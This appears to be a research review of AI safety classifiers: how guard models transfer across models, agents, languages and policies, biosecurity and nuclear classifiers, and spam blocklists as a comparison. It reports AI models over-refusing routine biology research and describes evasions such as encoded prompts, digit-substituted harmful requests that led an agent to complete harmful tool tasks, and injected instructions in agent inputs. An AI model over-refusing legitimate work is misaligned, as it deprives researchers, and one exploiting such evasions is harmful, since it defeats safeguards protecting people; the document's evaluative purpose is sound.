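|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion parameters) | 86.7 | 85.0 | −1.7 |
| PolyGuard (8 billion) | 84.8 | 82.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 83.7 | 83.6 | −0.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 81.1 | 82.0 | +0.9 |
| NemotronGuard (8 billion) | 79.0 | 84.0 | +5.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 65.5 | 66.8 | +1.3 |
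| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 62.0 | 51.2 | −10.8 |
| Llama Guard 1 (7 billion) | 31.1 | 40.9 | +9.8 |

Most of the stronger guards' scores differed by less than two points between the Qwen and Gemma answers, which is encouraging for a shared classifier. But NemotronGuard ranked ninth of the 18 guards on the Qwen answers and second on the Gemma answers, so a provider could choose the wrong guard by testing on another company's model. Guards did not reliably do better on models from their own family. ShieldGemma, which Google built from an earlier Gemma model, did much worse on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

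Some of the large shifts may come from how often the models gave harmful answers rather than from how they write. F1 depends on how common harmful answers are. A classifier that flagged everything would score 62% if 45% of the answers were harmful, and 50% if a third were. ShieldGemma wrongly flags a large share of harmless answers, so its score would drop in much the same way if the Gemma models had produced fewer harmful ones. The F1 scores alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

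The protected models were also small, so the result is good evidence that a strong guard can work on both of two small open models, but weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which can give more expert answers.

Safety classifiers may be less reliable on answers from new models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which guard models became overconfident when the answers came from a different model. They argue that a guard trained to produce a single verdict can learn to rely on a few telling phrases. In one of their examples, moving the words "credit card details" elsewhere in a request could reverse the verdict. A guard that relies on such cues could misjudge answers from a model that phrases things differently.

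In *Enmo Safety* (November 2026), Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues at Intel put one external layer on six models. The layer uses a list of keyword rules rather than a trained classifier. It compares each request with the rules, adds safety instructions to the prompt, marks outside documents as untrusted, and can replace a risky answer with a refusal. The table gives the share of 225 attacks that led to unsafe behaviour. The last column is the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the layer had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

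| Protected model | Without the layer | With the layer | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.210 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% | 0.648 |

The layer significantly improved safety on only two models, the two that were least safe without it. The other four had little room to improve. An unsafe rate of 4% is only nine of 225 results, and a change of a few could easily be chance. The two significant results are also uncertain, because Khan and colleagues ran each combination only once and made 18 such comparisons. About one of those would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the layer had no effect.

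The study is also only partly relevant to guard models, because the benefit seems to have come from the added instructions and the marking of documents rather than from detection. Attacks that the keyword rules flagged succeeded about as often as attacks they missed. Instructions work only as well as the protected model follows them, whereas a guard model can block a request itself. An early version of the layer included text to stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from refusing harmless tasks. When Khan and colleagues used the same text with GPT-5.3-Codex, which did not have that problem, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

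Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, varied the judge's vendor rather than the protected model's. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent's actions, such as shell commands and database queries, were safe. On a realistic set of actions kept out of development, fixed rules were right 48.1% of the time. Four language models from two providers were right 83.6% to 85.2% of the time and wrongly blocked almost nothing.

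The rules failed because many dangerous actions look the same as harmless ones. A rule can catch a command that deletes a whole file system, but a command that sends routine usage data to a company's server can also send stolen data to an attacker's. Yang wrote more rules, which raised overall accuracy to 56% but did not improve detection of attacks on databases or software supply chains. The four judges scored similarly, which suggests that a shared service would not have to depend on one vendor's model as its judge. Yang did not compare protected agents, so the scores do not show whether one judge works equally well for agents from different vendors. The confidence level at which a judge should overrule the rules also differed between providers, so a service that swapped judges would have to set it again.

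### A new version of the same model

Model updates are much more frequent than changes of vendor, but there is less evidence on them. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested a trained classifier on successive versions of one model. The Intel study included two versions of Claude Haiku, and the team used the older one, version 4.5, to develop its layer. With the layer, unsafe results fell from 4.0% to 0.9% on version 4.5 and from 5.3% to 4.4% on version 5.5. Neither change was statistically significant, so the smaller drop on the newer version may be due to chance.

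The same study found a more specific problem with version 5.5. When the keyword rules found nothing suspicious, the layer sent the model a message saying that no sign of harm had been detected and that it should complete the task. Khan and colleagues then disguised harmful requests by replacing letters with similar-looking digits. The rules missed nearly all of them, so the model received that message with almost every disguised request. Haiku 5.5 completed none of 25 harmful tool tasks without the layer and 16% with it. Rewording the message brought the figure back to zero. A provider that passes a shared classifier's "safe" verdict to its main model could create the same problem, and a new model version might give that verdict more weight than the old one.

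### From chat to agents

An agent can send email, move money or run commands, so a safeguard has to judge actions as well as text. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of agent material:

| Test material | Violations flagged | Permitted items wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tool calls that Ray collected and labelled | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo: 35 attackers' goals and 97 ordinary user tasks | 54% | 10% |

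AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The 54% detection rate represents 19 detections out of only 35 goals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

Both sets concern agents, so the gap does not measure the move from chat to agents. It more likely comes from the kind of violation. Llama Guard's categories describe harmful content, but an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as a payment, that is wrong only because the user never requested it. Ray gave the classifier the instruction without the conversation or the document it came from.

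A second experiment tested whether models use the source of an instruction when scoring risk. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and wording. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other, unauthorised, came from untrusted tool output. A 7-billion-parameter language model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the rest equally, and a half-billion-parameter model scored every pair equally. So a provider has to tell the classifier where each instruction came from, and the classifier has to be capable enough to use that information, which very small shared guards may not be.

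Good detection on a fixed list also does not guarantee protection in use. Ray ran an agent through 949 attack scenarios with and without a language model checking each tool call. Without a check, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of runs. A strict check reduced this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter check blocked 12% of calls and let 3.2% of attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a smaller paired test, five attacks succeeded only when the strict check was on, because the agent tried something different after a block.

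Agents that reason in writing add another kind of text to check. In Wu and colleagues' test, the 18 guards had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning. The F1 of WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped from 86% on prompts to 60% on reasoning. A model's reasoning may describe how to hide a weapon from airport security even if its final answer refuses to help, so a provider that displays the reasoning needs a guard that classifies it accurately.

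Pham and colleagues tried to train one small guard for several formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as longer conversations, records of one agent's actions, and records of several agents working together. They then trained UniGuard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to represent different versions of the same case in similar ways internally. The tests used agent records in an unfamiliar format (ATBench) and two sets of written policies (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

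| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent records (4 billion) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, built for policy violations (4 billion) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard (0.6 billion) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

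Pham and colleagues built UniGuard from the Qwen3Guard model in the second row, so the gains come from the extra training, not size. On ordinary prompts and answers, UniGuard stayed within about one point of Qwen3Guard. Leaving out the step that brings versions of a case together lowered average F1 on the three new tests by about 20 points.

Of the small guards in the table, UniGuard performs most evenly across tasks, but specialised guards still beat it on their own tasks, PolicyGuard by 23 points. Its training already included artificial agent records, so ATBench tests it on a new format, not a wholly new task. Pham and colleagues do not claim that it handles new kinds of harm or tools, and they warn that artificial records may be simpler than real ones. For a small provider that runs both a chatbot and an agent, one fairly good guard may be more practical than several specialised ones.

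### A new language

Guard models can do well in several languages, but some do much worse outside English. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba's report on its guard model, compares open guards on two multilingual sets of prompts. At its stricter setting, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 85.7%. YuFeng-XGuard averaged 83.9%, Llama Guard 3 averaged 57.3%, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 53.3%.

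One of the two sets, RTP-LX, counts toxic language as harmful, so low scores on it may reflect a different definition of harm. But some guards also did badly on the other set, which comes from PolyGuard's developers. NemotronGuard V2, an earlier NVIDIA guard, scored 57.5% on the PolyGuard set and 80.7% on WildGuardTest, an English set. YuFeng-XGuard scored 85.8% on the PolyGuard set and 86.6% on WildGuardTest.

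Alibaba attributes the difference partly to training data. Its early tests found weak results in several language families, including Slavic and Austronesian, so it translated a large safety dataset into 25 languages and removed examples whose labels no longer fitted after translation. This suggests that a shared project could improve coverage by adding data, without redesigning the classifier.

A classifier can perform poorly in one language and still have a good average across many. For example, HaloGuard's false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages would barely affect an average dominated by European languages. A provider with many users in one country needs the recall and false-positive rate for that country's languages.

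Comparing languages fairly is also difficult. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards, including several built by American companies, did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Wu and colleagues drew the English and Chinese prompts separately, so the Chinese ones may have been easier. A fairer test would use the same requests in both languages, with native speakers checking that the translations were equally harmful.

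Encoded text causes similar difficulties for guards, and attackers can choose it deliberately. Some of the *TRACE* prompts used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, or a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 fell from 86% to 35% on answers to encoded prompts, and PolyGuard's fell from 84% to 30% despite its training for 17 languages.

### A new policy

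A provider may want to add a rule that the classifier's makers never considered, or to change the limits of an existing one. Alibaba tested these separately. One test added new rules for an online shop to the policy, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The other test broadened or narrowed existing categories of harm.

| Classifier | Recall, new rules | Precision, new rules | Recall, changed categories | Precision, changed categories |
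|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, a general model, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

With new rules, the guards missed violations but almost never flagged a permitted item. When the policy changed familiar categories, they caught most violations, but between a third and a half of their flags were wrong. This may be because they kept applying a category's familiar meaning after the policy had narrowed it. If so, a provider should be especially careful when it relaxes a standard rule, for example to let a security company discuss malware.

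Alibaba designed both tests and trained its own guard, YuFeng-XGuard, on the same types of rule change, which probably favours it over gpt-oss-safeguard. The general Qwen model still had a higher F1 than YuFeng-XGuard in both tests, though it needed more computation. For a provider with an unusual policy and little traffic, a general language model may therefore work as well as a dedicated guard.

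A guard can also recognise that a request is harmful but put it in the wrong category. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard had the best F1 for separating safe prompts from unsafe ones, at 91%, but its F1 for assigning prompts to the benchmark's nine categories was only 17%. The best guard at assigning categories, gpt-oss-safeguard, reached 62%. These errors matter mainly when a provider responds differently to each category instead of blocking everything unsafe.

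### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) compares how guards from Alibaba, Google, IBM, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI classify the same 7,232 prompts. The prompts come from three public datasets, WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, the last of which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. NVIDIA, which made several of the tested guards, was a partner in the project. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it published the instructions it gave each model so that others can check the work.

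The comparison is useful for choosing a prompt filter for an English-language chatbot. It does not measure transfer to a new protected model, because the guards never received a model's answers. It also does not cover agents, which Artificial Analysis says future tests should include. The datasets date from 2023 and 2024, and the ToxicChat prompts come from people using Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The headline score gives each dataset equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

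Even on a shared dataset, the threshold can decide which guard looks best. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, the treatment of Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label changes the scores of the 8-billion-parameter version as follows:

| Test of prompts | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX, multilingual toxic language | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 63.7% |

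The same guard can do well or poorly on each test depending on its setting, and neither setting is best on both. A provider that copied the setting with the higher RTP-LX score would do worse on prompts like those in ToxicChat.

A confidence threshold can also become unreliable when the input changes. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between how confident a guard was and how often it was right. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, the gap was at most 9 percentage points on ordinary prompts and answers, but 40 to 49 points on agent records and unfamiliar policies. If a provider automatically blocks cases above 90% confidence and sends less certain ones to staff, a guard like this will misroute many cases. UniGuard's gap was 6 to 10 points. Removing the part of its training that corrected confidence hardly changed its F1 on ATBench but widened the gap from 8 to 26 points, so a provider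 cannot assume that a guard with a good F1 has reliable confidence scores.

Guards and tests also use different taxonomies, and testers handle the mismatch in different ways. Google's ShieldGemma has four standard categories, and Artificial Analysis gave it a broader written rule. Alibaba gave gpt-oss-safeguard the labelling standards from its own training data, and Artificial Analysis wrote a new policy for it. On ToxicChat, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 71.0% in Alibaba's tests and 79.8% in Mistral's. The policy text may explain some of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because Llama Guard 4, which has a fixed list of categories, also scored lower in Alibaba's tests (42.6%) than in Mistral's (51.0%). A difference of a few points between guards in separate reports is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

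Familiar test data can also raise a guard's score. Alibaba used S-Eval, a large public collection of harmful prompts, as a main source of training data for YuFeng-XGuard, and adopted its list of harms. S-Eval is also one of the seven tests of answers in Alibaba's report. YuFeng-XGuard scored 91.1% on it, while Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" counted as safe, scored 62.9%. YuFeng-XGuard has the higher average over all seven tests, 85.7% to 82.6%, but without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard leads by 85.9% to 84.9%. On prompts, YuFeng-XGuard still leads when S-Eval is left out.

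The unsafe prompts in *TRACE* also come from S-Eval, so YuFeng-XGuard has an advantage there, even if none of the test prompts were in its training data. Artificial Analysis has a similar problem with WildGuard, whose developers trained it on the companion dataset to WildGuardTest. Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by training their guard on examples from two datasets and comparing it with others on seven benchmarks they kept out of its training. This removes their own guard's advantage, but developers of the other guards may have trained on some of those benchmarks. A provider can avoid the problem by testing candidate guards on a private, labelled sample of its own traffic, which no guard's developers could have used.

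## Do general-purpose classifiers recognise requests for weapons help?

Most providers can't learn from a sample of their own traffic how a guard handles requests for weapons help, because they will have received few such requests and may not recognise the ones they have. They have to rely on tests that specialists write. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (August 2026) found that none of the six open guards it tested reliably separated concealed biological threats from ordinary research. LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI on biology tasks, ran the test soon after Mistral released Shieldstral without results for biosecurity.

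### Six open guards on 73 biology tasks

LatchBio used 33 red-team tasks, which are fictional requests that resemble research but conceal a hazard, and 40 routine tasks adapted from published studies. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard received a written policy against meaningful help with biological weapons or dangerous pathogens and toxins. The other four guards used their built-in categories. LatchBio gives full results for four of the six:

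| Guard model | Threats flagged (recall) | Routine tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron, from NVIDIA | 9% | 12% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold tried | 24% | Over half |
| Shieldstral, threshold with the most correct verdicts | 0% | 0% |

Of the other two, Qwen3Guard wrongly refused 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard refused 11.

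Because 40 of the 73 tasks are harmless, a guard that never flagged anything would score 55%. Llama Guard 4 had the best overall score, at 58%. It caught three quarters of the threats but also flagged more than half of the harmless tasks, and with so few tasks the gap between those two rates is not quite large enough to rule out chance. LatchBio reports an overall score of about 28% for Nemotron, but its other figures, which show Nemotron catching 9% of threats and accepting 88% of harmless tasks, imply about 52%. That is still worse than flagging nothing.

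Shieldstral gave the threats an average score of 0.005 and the routine tasks 0.072. With an average that low over 33 threats, no single threat can have averaged more than about 0.18, so Mistral's default threshold of 0.5 would have caught none of them. Lowering the threshold did not help, because the routine tasks tended to score higher. A randomly chosen threat had a 41% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen routine task, compared with 50% for guessing. With 73 tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, so it is safer to conclude that the score was no better than guessing on tasks like these than to conclude, as LatchBio does, that Shieldstral ranks them backwards.

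### Disease names and refusals

The routine tasks that the guards refused most often all named a disease or a well-known hazard. Five of the six guards refused a toolkit for editing the *Salmonella* genome, a gene drive against malaria (a genetic change designed to spread through mosquitoes), a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the guards associate these names with outbreaks and give too little weight to the task itself. This is plausible, but LatchBio did not test it directly, for example by changing only the disease name in a task.

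The guards' category labels also suggest that they did not identify what the tasks were about. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive task "Sexual Content". Llama Guard 4 applied its category covering biological weapons 34 times to routine research and three times to real threats. (These counts must include repeated runs, since it refused only 22 routine tasks.) It labelled the threats it caught mainly as "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files. A provider that switched on only the weapons category would therefore have missed nearly all the threats the guard caught.

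gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so its errors are easier to trace. It correctly described the malaria project as defensive, then flagged it because LatchBio's policy exempted defensive work only if it gave no meaningful help with weapons. A provider could fix that error by rewording the policy. The missed threats are harder to fix. In 84% of its runs on red-team tasks, the model concluded that the request was harmless, often after discussing the policy and the possibility of misuse. In one case it accepted the apparent purpose of the request without doing the biological analysis that would have exposed the hazard.

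More reasoning did not clearly help. When gpt-oss-safeguard judged a threat correctly, it wrote a median of 343 words, against 141 when it was wrong. On routine tasks, it wrote more when it was wrong, at 321 words against 202. LatchBio suggests that extra reasoning uncovers hidden threats but can also lead the model to refuse harmless work. A simpler explanation for both results is that the model writes more whenever it is going to flag something.

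### How much weight the test can bear

Because the sample is small, Llama Guard 4's true recall on tasks like these could be from about 59% to 87%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 13% to 41%. Llama Guard 4 probably does have higher recall than gpt-oss-safeguard, but the difference between gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron could be due to chance.

LatchBio tested only input checks and describes its work as a case study of one layer. An output check might catch some of the same threats if the answer makes the danger plainer. LatchBio pasted biological data files into the prompt, so the guards also had to read these files, including long stretches of raw sequence. WildGuard, unlike the other guards, sometimes stopped classifying and instead repeated phrases or invented sequences. On a real service, an AI agent might open such a file with a separate tool, and a guard that checked only the user's message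 would have even less information.

Most of these guards were also not built for biology. Only Llama Guard 4's category list explicitly mentions biological weapons. LatchBio argues that a safety classifier should handle such weapons anyway, because they are a central concern for AI companies. That is a reasonable standard for a provider choosing a guard today, but the test does not show what a text classifier could learn from suitable training data.

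It also doesn't show how the guards handle people who ask openly. Shieldstral did very well on HarmBench, where most of the harmful requests are plain. A general guard may stop a careless person who asks directly for help with a weapon but miss someone with enough training to disguise the request as research.

### Commercial filters on the full benchmark

LatchBio took its tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark that it had helped to create. Fourteen experts wrote the benchmark's 61 routine and 46 red-team tasks. The researchers tested 16 combinations of commercial models and agent software, which lets a model open files and run programs. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all run their own filters.

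Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could respond. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks for GPT-5.5, while the model refused 4%.

Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to wording, but the same correlation would appear if some companies set stricter thresholds than others. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, since a filter that analysed the biology should refuse the red-team tasks more often. But the routine tasks were generally full of alarming vocabulary, and the experts avoided obvious warning words in the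 red-team tasks. This makes the benchmark a hard test of whether a filter looks past wording, and it means the refusal rates are a poor estimate of how often a typical biologist gets refused.

In a second experiment, Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. They see this as preliminary evidence that reasoning helps. But GPT-5.5 also refused more routine tasks, rising from about 4% to 20% in one setup, so much of the change may just be greater caution.

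SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a milder picture of wrongful refusals. It reports that overcautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous knowledge and seldom refused plainly harmless biology. SecureBio tested models' responses to its own prompts, not separate guard models, so its result does not contradict LatchBio's. Performance can also improve, as LatchBio later found when an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6 got the best combined score of any model it had tried on the benchmark, well ahead of earlier versions. That score is for the whole product, and other providers cannot use its safeguards.

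### A classifier built with nuclear experts

A classifier can also start from specialist knowledge. In August 2025 Anthropic announced one it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a security classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company.

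Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial conversations to test it. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that the test contained few harmless prompts. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed threat. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300. If it was close to 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm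 rate of up to about 4%. A rate near that would be far too high for requests this rare.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that only discussed the events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is a useful check, though not an independent one, since the testers were Anthropic's own.

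The nuclear classifier's recall of about 95% is much higher than Llama Guard 4's 76%, but specialist knowledge may explain only part of the difference. Anthropic says its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas LatchBio chose threats that are hard to recognise. A fair comparison would run both kinds of classifier on the same prompts. The nuclear project is better evidence that a government can share enough of what it knows to build a working classifier without revealing its secrets.

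### What came of the plan to share it

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could use it to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. So the plan was mainly to share a method, and each company would run its own classifier.

There is little public sign that other companies have adopted Anthropic's method. The Frontier Model Forum's nuclear programme page, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, lists shared work on threats, testing and safeguards, but no common classifier. The Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) described workshops with nuclear security experts, who warned that progress on the risks was difficult without highly classified information. The Forum therefore set weapons development aside and concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of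 civilian sites. It mentions classifiers only as one possible safeguard, alongside options such as removing information from models. Companies may still have adopted Anthropic's method privately, since the Forum publishes its nuclear work only after experts have reviewed it.

A political dispute then put the partnership in doubt. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department, which oversees the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Other developers could in principle still work with the NNSA. But when only one agency can check a classifier's labels, a dispute with that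 agency can stop the classifier from improving.

### Why the training data is hard to share

The obvious way to improve general guards would be to train them on better examples. But a realistic request for weapons help, with an expert's note on what makes it dangerous, is itself useful to an attacker. An output classifier would need examples of dangerous answers too. Wintermute and colleagues published only two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest. This also keeps the tasks out of guards' training data, so future scores will mean more, but most guard developers cannot use them to find and fix their own errors. (Images of child sexual abuse raise a similar problem, because access to them is restricted as well.)

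Someone with unlimited access to a finished nuclear classifier could reword a question many times and learn which technical details raise the score. A hosted service could limit this by capping queries, but a provider that downloads the weights has no such cap.

Few people can label the examples, and it took 14 experts to write BioSecBench-Refusal's 107 tasks. Generating examples with a language model, as HaloGuard's developers did, works well when the harm is plain from the request. This is less promising for concealed threats, because a model that cannot recognise a threat cannot label it correctly. Secrecy also makes examples scarce. The NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

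Legitimate research also looks much like the work that a classifier should stop. One of the routine tasks is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which a scientist might need to develop an antivenom. The problem is different in nuclear security, where the Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, so it is hard to say which knowledge is harmful by itself.

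Experts who agree about the science may still disagree about what to block. Anthropic (2026) uses different standards even within its own range of models. Its filters for Claude Opus 5.5 also limit biology research that could do either good or harm, while those for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are narrower. Across the industry, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% when *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models the same biology prompts.

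A shared biology classifier would therefore be more useful if it reported the type and level of risk and let each provider decide what to block. Two benchmarks already make some of these distinctions. BioSecBench-Refusal labels each task by biosafety level, type of biological agent and kind of risk. BioTIER (Marshall et al., 2026) sorts biological content into three sets, one of which is for knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. A provider could block that set for everyone and open the others to verified scientists, if the classifier could tell the sets apart.

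## How do shared spam blocklists work, and how far does the comparison hold?

The operator of a spam blocklist publishes the addresses of email senders it considers abusive, and each mail server that consults the list chooses what to do with their messages. Popular lists serve tens of thousands of sites, regardless of their mail software, so they are a natural model for a classifier that many AI providers could share.

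### How a mail server checks a sender

Most blocklists use the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers normally use to turn a name into a numerical IP address. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the method. Suppose a server with the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver an email, and the receiving server uses a list at bad.example.com.

1. The receiving server reverses the four parts of the sender's address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
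2. It adds the list's domain and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. If the sender is on the list, the reply is a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2. If not, the reply is that no such name exists.
4. The receiving server applies its own rule. It may refuse the message, or add the result to a score that also depends on other checks.

The blocklist operator can attach a short explanation to each entry, which the receiving server can include in its refusal to the sender. The operator can also return different dummy addresses to indicate different problems, such as spam or malware infection. The lookup contains only the sender's address, so the operator never receives the email, although it can estimate how much mail an address sends from the number of lookups.

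Mail servers store each reply for a period that the operator sets, which may be only a few minutes for a list of active spam sources.

### From one list to Spamhaus

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. They first distributed it to network routers, which blocked all traffic from those addresses, and then created a DNS version for people who wanted to block only email. Spammers responded by sending spam through other people's badly secured servers, so people created new lists of those servers. By 2012 there were more than 700 public lists (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*).

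The best-known operator is the Spamhaus Project, a non-profit that Steve Linford founded in London in 1998. According to *Protecting users since 1998*, Spamhaus launched its first blocklist in 2001 and later added lists of hijacked computers, addresses that should not be sending email directly, and domain names. It is now based in Andorra and says it protects 4.5 billion users. Spamhaus still gives away its older lists, while a partner company supplies data to organisations that need it quickly and in bulk.

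Independent evidence also suggests that Spamhaus dominates. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 190 million delivery-failure messages that Coremail, a large Chinese email company, received over 15 months. Mail servers for 307,244 domains named a blocklist in these messages. More than 90% of the domains used Spamhaus, and about 95% relied on only one list. Microsoft's Outlook service handled the mail for about 60% of the domains, so these were not all separate decisions. The domain total is an undercount because some servers refuse mail without naming the list they used.

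There is less evidence on accuracy, and much of it is old. Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, checked four lists against about a million emails that reached one academic network over ten days:

| Blocklist | Spam missed | Legitimate email wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |

About 21% of the spam came from sources that were on none of the lists. Most of these sources had sent very few messages to the network, and many appeared for only a second. SORBS had listed six of Google's mail servers, which carried a lot of legitimate email.

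The labels came from SpamAssassin, a spam filter that missed about 5% of spam in a check against hand-sorted mailboxes. The labels also depended on the filter's threshold. When Sinha and colleagues raised the score at which an email counted as spam from 5 to 5.5, the share of legitimate email that Spamhaus appeared to flag wrongly rose from 0.6% to 4%.

*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023), a more recent test, covered scanners (machines that probe networks for weaknesses) rather than spam. It reports that the top free lists identified about half of the scanners, with few false positives, and explains that operators would rather miss attackers than list innocent addresses. That preference is sensible for a lightweight first check with other filters behind it.

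### Wrongful listings and how to undo them

An innocent sender can be listed because it shares an address with a spammer, or because a spammer used the address before. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) found reused addresses on more than half of 151 public lists. One such entry could affect up to 78 legitimate users, and entries could last up to 44 days.

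The harm from a wrong entry depends on how the receiver uses the list. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) describes a survey of 65 network operators, 85% of whom relied on external lists. The survey found that 59% used lists to block traffic directly, and 35% used them to send suspicious traffic to a more sophisticated check, where a wrong entry does less damage.

Lewis and Sergeant say that a blocklist operator should publish its criteria, let entries expire, and answer removal requests within two days, or seven at most. It should never charge for removal, because charging comes close to extortion. Many automated lists can safely remove an address on request without asking questions, because they will soon detect the sender again if it is still sending spam. Lewis and Sergeant also hold that the mail administrator who chooses a list remains responsible for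 what it blocks.

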